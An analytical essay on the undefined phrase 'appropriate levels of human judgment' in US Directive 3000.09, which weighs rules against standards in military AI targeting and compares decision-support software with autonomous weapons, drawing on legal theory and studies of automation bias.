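# Vague standards or concrete rules for human judgment in military AI

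## What the human-judgment standards say and what they leave open

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its central sentence requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", according to the definition that the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive first came out in 2012. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Neither the current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), nor its predecessor defines "appropriate levels of human judgment".

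The gap is deliberate, and people who work on military AI disagree about whether it is wise. Defenders say that the right amount of judgment varies with the situation, that technology changes faster than detailed rules can, and that commanders need discretion. Critics in think tanks, universities and humanitarian organisations reply that nobody can train people to an undefined standard, test a system against it or hold anyone to account under it. Most of this argument developed around weapons, but much of the AI that armed forces now use only sifts surveillance or proposes targets, and a person decides what to do. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, helping American troops identify likely targets in the war in Iran. Knowing which official texts apply to such software helps in judging whether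 the same arguments do.

### What the sentence leaves open

The sentence requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgment. The Department of Defense addresses whether they do so in a separate paragraph, which requires people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to act "with appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and how the military may use force. "Appropriate care" has no definition either.

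A hypothetical drone can circle over a road for six hours and attack any vehicle of a type it recognises. The directive doesn't specify how much time someone must spend judging whether to use force, how much information they must review, or how confident they must be in the software. "Commanders and operators" covers both the colonel who approved the mission and the sergeant who launched the drone, but the sentence doesn't divide the work between them. It also doesn't specify when they must exercise judgment. The colonel might think carefully about the road, the hour and the likely traffic before launch, with nobody looking again afterwards, or the sergeant might confirm each vehicle as the drone finds it. Both arrangements involve human judgment over the use of force at some point, and a reviewer could approve either.

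The directive regulates weapons that, by definition, can engage targets with no further human input. It exempts some of them, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden missile attack, from the extra senior review. A human "in the loop" usually means someone who must approve each action, while a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene. The directive does not require either arrangement across the board. One official described it as stricter than it is, citing it in a statement to NOTUS for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop".

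Other parts of the text are much more specific. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Named senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with a short list of exceptions. The drafters could therefore write specific requirements, but they chose not to specify how much human judgment is required.

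### Rules, standards and open texture

Legal theory distinguishes rules, whose content drafters fix before anyone acts, from standards, whose content people settle case by case when they apply them. "No vehicles in the park" is a rule, and "no behaviour that unreasonably disturbs other visitors" is a standard. In the military, an order that requires two independent sources before a strike is a rule, while "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a standard.

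Rules have their own problem, which philosophers call open texture. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in his 1945 essay "Verifiability". He argued that however carefully people define a general term, they cannot foresee every case, and an unforeseen one may leave them unsure whether the term applies. He distinguished this from ordinary vagueness. A stricter definition would remove the vagueness of "heap" in daily use, but no definition can rule out every unforeseen case.

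The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, most fully in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule against vehicles in the park. A car is plainly a vehicle. Roller skates and toy cars are harder to classify, and an electric scooter is harder still if the sign was written before electric scooters existed. The two-source order has the same weakness. Suppose a program merges drone video with an intercepted phone call and reports one probable command post. The officer who wrote the order was thinking of two analysts who had not spoken to each other. The order therefore doesn't settle whether the merged report counts as two sources or one, since the program may have used the call to interpret the video.

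Undefined wording is often defended on the ground that no definition could anticipate every future weapon. This is true, but every rule has the same limit. "Appropriate" is already vague in the most ordinary cases, whereas the two-source order is clear in most cases and doubtful at the edges. A definition of "appropriate" would remove much of its vagueness but not its open texture. Open texture alone does not determine whether that gain would be worth the loss of flexibility.

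### Software that only advises

A decision-support system, or decision aid, is software that informs, ranks or recommends while a human makes the decision. Examples range from a map that plots friendly units to a program that scores buildings as possible targets. The Pentagon's current AI work includes such tools. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, looked at ten of the more than 300 Pentagon projects that use AI in 2026, including tools to identify targets automatically, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions.

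Directive 3000.09 mostly does not apply to them. The Department of Defense's 2023 text lists seven exclusions: cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The seventh is new, as the list in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) ends with unexploded ordnance. But the 2012 version already applied only to weapon systems, so the addition probably clarified the directive's scope without changing it.

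Whether the directive covers a piece of software depends on whether it is part of a weapon, not on what it does. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find possible targets and cue them to an operator, as long as the operator makes the selection, so the policy covers recognition software built into a missile system. It does not cover similar software on a headquarters computer that produces a list for an officer who then orders an air strike, even if the officer relies on it just as heavily. The terms that set this boundary are also disputed. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the directive's definitions should be updated but keep their basic structure, because people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

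The closest thing to a human-judgment standard for the headquarters program is in the AI ethics principles that the secretary of defense adopted by memorandum on 21 February 2020. The five principles are titled responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and the Department of Defense reproduces them in the 2023 directive. Under the "responsible" principle, personnel are to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI.

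The weapons sentence constrains a machine's design, and a reviewer can at least check whether a finished design lets a person intervene. The 2020 principle resembles it but governs the conduct of everyone who builds or uses AI in the department, for any purpose. It covers logistics forecasts as well as target lists and does not mention force. So the more general of the two norms applies to the advice behind a strike. An AI-enabled weapon comes under both, since the directive makes the ethics principles binding on weapons, but a separate decision aid comes under only the principle. The law of war and the rules of engagement also bind whoever orders the strike, whatever software that person used, but they regulate the attack and contain little about how an officer should treat a machine's recommendation.

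The directive also orders several Pentagon offices to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the ethics principles into practice, which comes close to admitting that the principles are not concrete or testable now.

Their legal weight is modest too. In 2021 the department followed the principles with a second memorandum setting out six tenets of "responsible AI". Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's review, told the reporters that the memo was "not a department instruction", though people who build AI at the Pentagon understood it to be important. Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Officials on four of them said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ adds that the office that helps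 teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects, some at an early stage and all described by their own officials, cannot show how the whole department behaves, but they do show that a project can go forward while its managers say openly that it departs from the guidance.

### The British, NATO and campaigners' wording

Other official texts set similar standards. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in October 2021, repeat the American ethics phrase, "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and add that clear human responsibility must apply. Like the American principles, they cover AI in general, including decision aids. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepts that this can mean live supervision or limits that people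 set on the system beforehand. "Involvement" seems to demand less than "judgment", since a person can be involved without weighing anything up. Many states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013. Control suggests the power to direct and stop a weapon, while judgment suggests a decision about whether to use it. Article 36 has listed elements of such control, including accurate information for the user and the chance to intervene in time, but governments have never agreed on a definition. "Meaningful" is also a standard rather than a concrete rule, and using it in place of "appropriate" would change the emphasis more than the amount of guidance an officer gets.

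### From 2012 to the missing update

The American phrase predates most of the technology it now covers. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first directive on 21 November 2012, and an amendment in 2017 changed only titles and references. Kathleen Hicks, who held the same post under President Biden, approved the replacement on 25 January 2023. It changed one word in the key sentence, so that weapons "will" rather than "shall" be designed to allow human judgment.

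Officials stressed continuity at the time. The Pentagon's own story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (ASDNews, 2023), describes the core of the directive as "unchanged". *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (Army Recognition) quotes an official calling the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Horowitz, the official assigned to update the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "continues to require" designs that allow appropriate human judgment.

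The wording around the phrase became more specific. The 2012 version limits an engagement in time, and the 2023 version adds geographic area and other constraints. The 2012 version called for an interface that trained operators could readily understand, and the 2023 version specifies that it should indicate who does what. The 2023 version also adds the ethics principles. These changes add rules about how the weapon behaves but don't specify how much judgment the person must exercise.

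President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. The update must ensure that the department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and commanders remain accountable for the use of AI at every level. The memorandum does not contain the words "human judgment". Its closest phrase is "appropriate human oversight", in a passage criticizing America's competitors for using AI with little regard for it.

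The same memorandum also rescinds NSM-25, the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security, and its accompanying guidance. It orders a new policy on the use of AI in national security systems within 90 days. That policy could in principle contain the specific duties for advisory software that Directive 3000.09 lacks, though the order itself prescribes none.

The 2023 directive is the latest public version, and it still contains the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays the *Washington Post*, reports that the government had not published an update by late September (谭, 2026). No press report of a release had appeared by the beginning of December, though an unpublished revision is possible.

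It is hard to judge whether the phrase will survive the revision. 谭 also relays that on the last day of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in September, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from a draft, including human review of AI-identified targets before a strike. The account is second-hand and concerns a negotiating text, so it is weak evidence about the directive, but it does suggest that the administration dislikes specific obligations. An open phrase such as "appropriate levels" would be easier for it to accept.

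The Senate's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the weapons directive's wording to decision support and write it into law, but as NOTUS points out, the bill contains no detail about what that judgment would involve. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the bill cleared committee by 18 votes to 9 but failed a procedural vote in July, and by mid-November staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise with the version that the House had passed. If Congress does not enact a final text before 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the work starts again under new committee leaders.

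## How lawyers choose between a rule and a standard

Whoever finishes the new directive or the defence bill can decide now what "appropriate" human judgment requires, or leave that to the people who apply the phrase later. Legislatures face the same choice with speed limits, pollution and taxes. Much of the modern thinking about it goes back to Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which treats the choice as a question of cost.

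### Kaplow's comparison of costs

Kaplow, who teaches at Harvard Law School, bases his analysis on a difference in timing between rules and standards. A legislature that bans driving over 55 miles an hour decides in advance what is too fast, so a court only has to determine how fast the car was going. If the legislature instead bans "excessive speed", the court has to decide after the drive both how fast the car was going and whether that was excessive.

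Setting a numerical speed limit takes effort, because someone has to study accidents, road surfaces and the value of drivers' time. Banning "excessive" speed takes almost none, but drivers, police officers and judges then have to work out what "excessive" means, and do so again on the next road. The more often similar cases come up, the more worthwhile it is to do the work once, in advance.

From late 1995, Montana had a standard instead of a numerical daytime speed limit for cars on its highways, requiring only that people drive in a "reasonable and prudent" manner. In 1998 the state's supreme court overturned the speeding conviction of a man stopped for driving 85 miles an hour, ruling that drivers could not tell from the statute what speed would break it. The legislature restored a numerical limit the next year.

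Kaplow also looks at how people behave before any case reaches court. They are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires. Under a standard, they have to predict what a judge will later decide, so some pay for advice and others guess. An officer with ten minutes to approve a strike would have to call a legal adviser for advice, if one is available.

The core of the argument fits into a short formula. Let P be the cost of writing the norm, which its author pays once. Let a be the cost of applying it to one case, counting both the person who has to decide and anyone who reviews the decision. Let e be the average cost per case of wrong results. Over n cases the norm then costs P + n(a + e) in total, and the rule is cheaper than the standard once the number of cases exceeds

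(P_rule − P_standard) / [(a_standard + e_standard) − (a_rule + e_rule)]

provided that the bottom line is positive. The top line is the extra cost of writing the rule. The bottom line is what the rule saves on each case.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a headquarters wants to regulate how its officers check proposed targets. A rule costs 500 to write and a standard costs 50. Applying the rule costs 1 per target, and applying the standard costs 3. Errors cost an average of 2 per target under the rule and 1.5 under the standard, because officers with discretion can handle some unusual cases that the rule gets wrong. The total per target is therefore 3 under the rule and 4.5 under the standard. The rule costs 450 more to write but saves 1.5 per target, so it breaks even at 300 targets.

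| Targets checked | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 500 |
| 300 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 3,500 | 4,550 |

Real values for the formula would be very hard to get, partly because someone would have to measure staff hours and dead civilians in the same unit. The formula is more useful for seeing whether a change favors a rule or a standard. For example, a rule that goes out of date after a hundred targets never saves enough to justify the work of writing it.

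The count should also include only cases similar enough for the same rule to fit. If the targets fall into five kinds and each kind needs its own rule at 500, the five rules come to 2,500 and the break-even point rises from 300 targets to about 1,630. Directive 3000.09 covers cases as different as a drone hunting vehicles along a road and a ship's defences against incoming missiles, and one rule about how much judgment an operator must exercise would fit at least one of them badly. Officers who check the same program's proposals every day face a narrower and more repetitive question. A standard could therefore make sense in a policy for the whole department, and a rule in the standing orders of a single headquarters.

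Courts can make a standard easier to apply over time. Once a judge has decided that driving at 80 was excessive on a certain stretch of road, later drivers and judges can rely on that decision, and the standard gradually becomes more like a rule. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, therefore includes precedent in the comparison. But precedent only helps people who can find it, so a colonel's view of how much checking was appropriate in one case won't help another unit unless someone writes it down and circulates it.

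### Over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules

A rule leads to errors because it generalises. Frederick Schauer's philosophical study *Playing by the Rules* (1991) treats a rule as a generalisation that people have agreed to be bound by. Suppose a restaurant owner puts up a "No dogs" sign so that customers can eat in peace, since dogs are fairly likely to disturb them. The rule is over-inclusive because it catches cases its purpose does not cover, such as a placid old spaniel, and under-inclusive because it misses cases its purpose does cover, such as a man shouting into his phone. In a review of the book, the philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew gives the example of the American drinking age, which is under-inclusive to the extent that some people over 21 cannot drink responsibly.

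An order might require two independent sources before a strike, to keep officers from hitting the wrong target. Such an order can also be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. If a surveillance crew watched a launcher fire rockets but had no second source, the order would forbid a strike on a target that nobody doubts. It would allow a strike on a building that two independent sources confirmed was a command post, even if their information was a month old and families had since replaced the soldiers there.

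DeCew stresses that Schauer does not think such rules defective. When a rule and its purpose don't match, people often keep the rule rather than revise it, so it still controls decisions in cases where it plainly fails its purpose. Schauer calls this entrenchment, and without it there would be no rule. An order requiring a second source is only advice if officers may skip that source whenever they think one is enough.

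According to Schauer, one reason to accept a rule that sometimes gives the wrong result is that rules distribute power among decision-makers. Whoever wrote the two-source order took a decision away from the officer on shift. That is sensible if the officer is more likely to be wrong about when to make an exception than the order is to give the wrong result.

A rule gives wrong results more often when cases are more varied. If each wrong result at the invented headquarters costs 20, the rule's error cost of 2 means that it goes wrong in 10 per cent of cases. If the targets become more varied and the rule goes wrong in 15 per cent, its error cost rises to 3. The rule then saves only 0.5 per target, and the break-even point rises from 300 targets to 900. At 17.5 per cent the saving disappears. Above that rate, the standard costs less however many targets there are, because the rule then costs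 more per target.

That calculation is biased towards the standard, because it holds the officers' error cost at 1.5 while their work gets harder. If they are rushed and approve most of the software's proposals with little scrutiny, their error cost might be 2.5, and the break-even point against the original rule would fall to 180. When a wrong result would do great harm, accuracy matters more and the time that a rule saves matters less, so high stakes favour whichever would get more cases right, which could be the rule or the officers' discretion.

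Kaplow separates how detailed a norm is from when its content is set. This avoids a comparison that critics of rules tend to make, between a crude rule and a standard applied by a thoughtful person who has all the facts. A rule can distinguish dozens of situations, and a busy official can apply a standard after checking only one or two facts. Much of the over-inclusiveness that people blame on rules comes from simplicity. Adding detail reduces it, but a longer rule takes more work to write and apply, and open texture means that some cases will still surprise its author.

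### How people behave under vague and specific norms

The legal scholar Yuval Feldman has run several experiments on the wording of norms. In *Are all legal probabilities created equal?* (2009), he and Doron Teichman gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States versions of a hypothetical scenario. The expected sanction was the same in every version, but in some, punishment was uncertain because the law was imprecise, and in others because the authorities enforced a clear law imperfectly. The students were less likely to comply when the law was imprecise. Someone who cared only about the expected penalty would have treated the versions alike, so the vagueness itself seems to have mattered. A plausible explanation is that a vague law makes it easier for people to tell themselves that what they want to do is allowed.

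In an earlier experiment, *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, Feldman and Harel (2008) found that the choice between a rule and a standard affected compliance only when participants also had information about social norms. If this holds more widely, the effect of an undefined phrase depends partly on what people think is normal around them. People in a military unit see plenty of evidence of what is normal there. A new officer in a targeting cell, for example, sees within days how long everyone else looks at a recommendation before approving it.

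It also matters whether the rule or its enforcement is uncertain. *Ambiguity and legal compliance* reports a survey of 1,147 experienced drivers, who watched videos of a car speeding on an interstate highway under circumstances that the researchers varied. The drivers generally chose to slow down as their chances of getting caught became more ambiguous. Ambiguity deterred them more when those chances were low than when they were high. This gives some support to the idea that uncertainty makes people careful, but the study made enforcement uncertain and not the speed limit, so it is poor support for leaving a duty undefined.

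An officer may be willing to do the right thing but not know what it is. In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017) asked people to edit a document, a task on which they could do the minimum or much more. The instructions were general or detailed, did or did not appeal to good faith, and came with or without monitoring, in all eight combinations. The researchers expected detail plus monitoring to improve compliance but harm performance and trust, and expected detail to work better alongside an appeal to good faith. People with detailed instructions performed better than people with vague ones. This goes against the common worry that detail encourages people to do only the minimum, at least on tasks like editing, where they need the guidance.

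People may struggle to tell what a standard requires of them. *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* asked 215 law students how likely a court was to decide each of four cases a certain way. The paper's model predicts that estimates will vary widely and follow each forecaster's own opinion of the case, and the results largely fitted it. The paper attributes this to limited knowledge of the applicable standard rather than to a cognitive bias, because people who don't know how a court draws the line have little better to go on than their own views. Two officers guessing what a later investigation would call "appropriate" could likewise reach opposite answers, each sincerely expecting the investigators to agree with them.

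None of these experiments involved soldiers under orders, and the compliance results are the least likely to hold for them. An officer who cuts a check short usually gains nothing personally; the pressure to do so comes from lack of time and the risk that troops will die if the strike is late. Officers can also ask a superior what a vague order means, which a motorist cannot do with a statute, and they can go to prison for disobeying a clear order. Unlike soldiers in combat, students who answer questions about a hypothetical scenario are neither exhausted nor afraid, and exhaustion and fear probably make a vague instruction harder to apply.

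The law students' results seem more likely to carry over, because they depend on missing information rather than temptation. Officers who have trained together may agree more than students do, but only if their training gave the phrase a shared meaning. It is less clear whether the editing result carries over. Detailed guidance should help an officer who lacks it, as it helped the editors. But anyone can compare an edited page with a correct one, whereas whoever writes a targeting order may never learn whether a strike hit the right people, and so may write detailed instructions that are wrong.

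### Forms between a rule and a standard

Few legal systems rely on pure rules or pure standards. Many American states combine a posted speed limit with a duty to drive no faster than conditions allow, so a driver doing 50 mph in thick fog can break the law even where the limit is 55. Drafters of military policy could also mix rules and standards in several ways.

They could write a rule with exceptions. Suppose all the rule's errors at the invented headquarters fall in an unusual tenth of the cases. Officers apply the rule to the ordinary targets at a cost of 1 each and make no errors. They use their judgment on the unusual targets at a cost of 3 each and get half of them right, which cuts the average error cost for those targets from 20 to 10 each. The average total cost per target is then 2.2, compared with 3 under the plain rule. Even if writing the rule and the standard together costs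 550, the combination becomes cheaper than a pure standard at 218 targets, while the plain rule does so just after 300.

The arithmetic is optimistic because it leaves out the effort of recognising an unusual case. An exception for "urgent" targets is itself a standard, and in a busy week every target may look urgent. The drafters can narrow the exception by listing the permitted reasons or requiring an officer outside the targeting cell to approve each use. Outside approval leaves "urgent" vague but takes the decision away from the officer who is in a hurry.

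A list of factors gives less direction than a rule. Under the American law of fair use, which governs when people may copy protected work without permission, judges must consider four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, but the law does not set how much weight each factor deserves. A similar list for target recommendations might include the age of the imagery, the software's record in that terrain and the number of people nearby. Officers would be less likely to overlook something important, and a reviewer could ask about each item. But two officers could both follow the list correctly and still disagree.

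With a rebuttable presumption, the drafters choose an answer that stands until someone produces enough evidence against it. The law of war already contains one: Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. For software, drafters could presume that a recommended target is unverified until an officer confirms it from material that the program did not use. This puts the burden on the person who wants to strike. If the drafters do not specify how much evidence is enough, a determined officer may find the presumption easy to overcome.

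Finally, a standard can include a fixed minimum. An order might require appropriate judgment in every case and add that nobody may approve a strike without first viewing the most recent image of the target. The minimum is easy to apply and to check afterwards. Everything else is left to the officer's judgment, including whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, which the law of war leaves to another standard, proportionality. The risk is that officers view the image and consider nothing else. The editing experiment is mildly encouraging on this point, since detailed instructions improved performance. But Boussalis and colleagues had reason to worry about combining such instructions with monitoring, and checking later whether officers viewed the image is a form of monitoring.

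The fixed minimums in Directive 3000.09 mostly concern the machine and the approval process, and none of them covers the operator's own judgment.

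## What the human does with a decision aid, compared with a weapon

Anyone who wants to regulate an operator's judgment needs to know when the operator exercises it. The timing is different when software proposes targets than when a weapon selects its own.

### One target through a command post

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes targeting as a cycle in which staff designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets, and can use decision aids at any step. Procedures differ between countries and operations, so the case below is invented and simplified.

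Staff at a headquarters are looking for mobile rocket launchers. They feed drone video, satellite images and intercepted phone calls into a program trained on earlier examples. The program marks a warehouse outside a town as a probable launcher store and gives it a score of 0.87. People have already shaped this result by deciding which training examples counted as launcher stores and by setting the score a building needs to appear on the analysts' screens. If they had set that score at 0.9, the analysts would not have been shown the warehouse.

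The score is easy to misread. At best, it means that in testing, about 87 of every 100 buildings with that score were launcher stores. It is less reliable if the enemy has since changed its habits, and it does not indicate who else uses the warehouse.

An analyst then opens the file. A thorough analyst checks the date of each image, considers innocent reasons for the lorries outside and looks for a source that the program did not use. A legal adviser considers whether the warehouse is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Zhou and Greipl, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross and a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argue that such assessments depend too much on context to be turned into formulas, so software may inform but must not replace them. Finally, the commander, who can leave even a lawful target alone, decides whether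 to strike, with which weapon and at what hour.

The analyst, the adviser and the commander are each supposed to exercise judgment. But the adviser may work from the analyst's file and the commander from a summary of it, so only the analyst looks at the underlying evidence. If the analyst fails to notice that an image is out of date, the adviser and the commander can both be careful and still be wrong.

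On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that investigators had found the United States responsible. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats the strike as an example of what happens when outdated or incomplete intelligence is fed into systems designed to turn it into operations faster. Old information can also mislead a headquarters that uses no software, but a faster process leaves people less time to notice the problem.

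### A weapon from activation to impact

The sequence is shorter for the drone that searches a road for one type of vehicle for six hours. Before launch, staff estimate the traffic, a legal adviser considers whether attacks on that type of vehicle in that place would be lawful, and the colonel approves the mission. The sergeant enters the limits and launches the drone. In the fourth hour its camera picks up a lorry, and the software compares the image with a stored profile. The match passes a threshold and the drone dives, without anyone having looked at that lorry.

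The colonel had to judge a forecast that covered every vehicle the drone might meet. If the lorry has pulled up beside a bus, the attack goes ahead unless the software can detect the problem or the sergeant is watching and can stop it. In the command post, by contrast, the commander approves an attack on one particular building and can ask for a new image first.

| Stage | Decision aid | Autonomous weapon |
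|---|---|---|
| Before use | People choose the data and the score threshold | People choose the target profile, area and time limit |
| Finding the target | The program proposes the warehouse | The weapon detects the lorry |
| Checking it | The analyst and legal adviser examine the warehouse | Nobody has to examine the lorry |
| Deciding to attack | The commander approves this strike | The commander approved the mission hours earlier |
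| Until impact | The commander or the aircrew may call off the strike | A supervisor may stop the weapon, if there is one and time allows |

### Differences that affect the argument

A decision aid, by definition, leaves the decision to a human. A requirement for human judgment that would change a weapon's design has no effect on the warehouse program, because the program cannot strike anything. The requirement leaves open how well the analyst and the commander decide, and a reviewer can't find that out by inspecting the software's controls.

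A decision aid may do many jobs. Commentary from Georgia Tech describes Anthropic's Claude, which is embedded in the American military's Maven Smart System, as a decision support system and not a weapon. It also lists logistics, communications and administration among the tasks modern forces do with digital applications. Klare reports that officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons in the Iran campaign. A rule written for the whole system would apply the same requirements to a fuel forecast as to a proposed air strike. Drafters can avoid much of this problem by attaching the rule to the task instead of the software.

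Similar decisions also recur far more often. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) uses illustrative figures to contrast a human-led process that might find 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. The invented headquarters broke even on its rule at 300 targets, which the human-led process would take three years to reach and the AI system six days. Kaplow's argument for rules is therefore much stronger for the routine review of similar targets.

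The number of targets a decision aid produces could lead to harm even if officers judged every target correctly. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require armed forces to carry out every one, and they have often left targets alone because they lacked the capacity to find or strike them. Shereshevsky worries that decision aids remove this limit, which would allow far more destruction even if every strike were lawful. He presents this as a theoretical argument. It is hard to test because a determined army might also destroy a city with targets it found by hand.

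Time pressure varies more for decision aids than for the weapons that get most of the attention. A ship's crew may have seconds to respond to an incoming missile, while a planned target such as a bridge can stay on a list for weeks. Software may speed up the second kind of decision even when there is no need. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that in the Iran war, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. That speed is justified when a launcher is about to fire. For a bridge, the pressure may come only from the number of other candidate targets waiting on the screen, and a commander who says there was no time to check may mean that the headquarters' own schedule left none.

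The result depends on the human and the machine together. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recounts nearly the opposite happening in 2003, when errors in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification, along with an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

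Competent people using good software do not reliably get good results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. The warehouse program's test results would therefore be weak evidence of how often the headquarters strikes the wrong building.

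### How approval can outlast judgment

Zhou and Greipl warn of a "human rubber stamp", a person who launches an attack because a system recommended it, without assessing whether the attack is lawful. Workload alone can cause this. An analyst with an eight-hour shift and 50 candidate targets has a little under ten minutes for each. If the program produces 500, the analyst has less than a minute for each, though each still needs approval. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an American corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Output per person was thus about a hundred times higher, and human attention per target could fall by the same factor.

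Even with enough time, an analyst who checks the warehouse by looking at the same images the program used, with a box already drawn around the building, is unlikely to find anything the program missed. Zhou and Greipl also point out that when several aids build on one another, a single error can spread through the whole process. A later confirmation may then come from a program that relied on the first program's mistake.

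A decision aid's good record can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has confirmed 200 correct proposals has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Some extra trust in such a program is reasonable, but it leaves the analyst less alert to the rare mistake the check is meant to catch.

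### Experiments on following machine advice

The largest military-themed experiment is Horowitz and Kahn's, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

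People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's interpretation is that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But the figures include switches towards both right and wrong advice, so they measure how readily people took the advice, not how often they made mistakes.

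Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. On the easier trials, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that both groups were much more prone to distrust than to excessive trust.

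These percentages are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. When it was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, according to the paper's statistical model. The 44.4 per cent also seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. The paper counts 516 easier trials with AI advice, close to the total of about 524 expected if none were excluded, given 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. If so, the 44.4 per cent greatly overstates how often cadets refused good advice, and the conclusion about distrust doesn't follow. The 8.3 per cent would also be too low, because wrong advice cannot mislead someone who has already made the same mistake.

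The gap between cadets and civilians is more convincing because it remained after the researchers adjusted for skill at the task. Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helps but say they cannot prove it.

Two other studies of military participants found little sign of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. Giving them more detailed information closed the gap.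 This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust software over people. It is weaker evidence that they check proposals enough, because an officer can trust human sources more and still approve too many proposals from both. The experiments also involved no real strikes.

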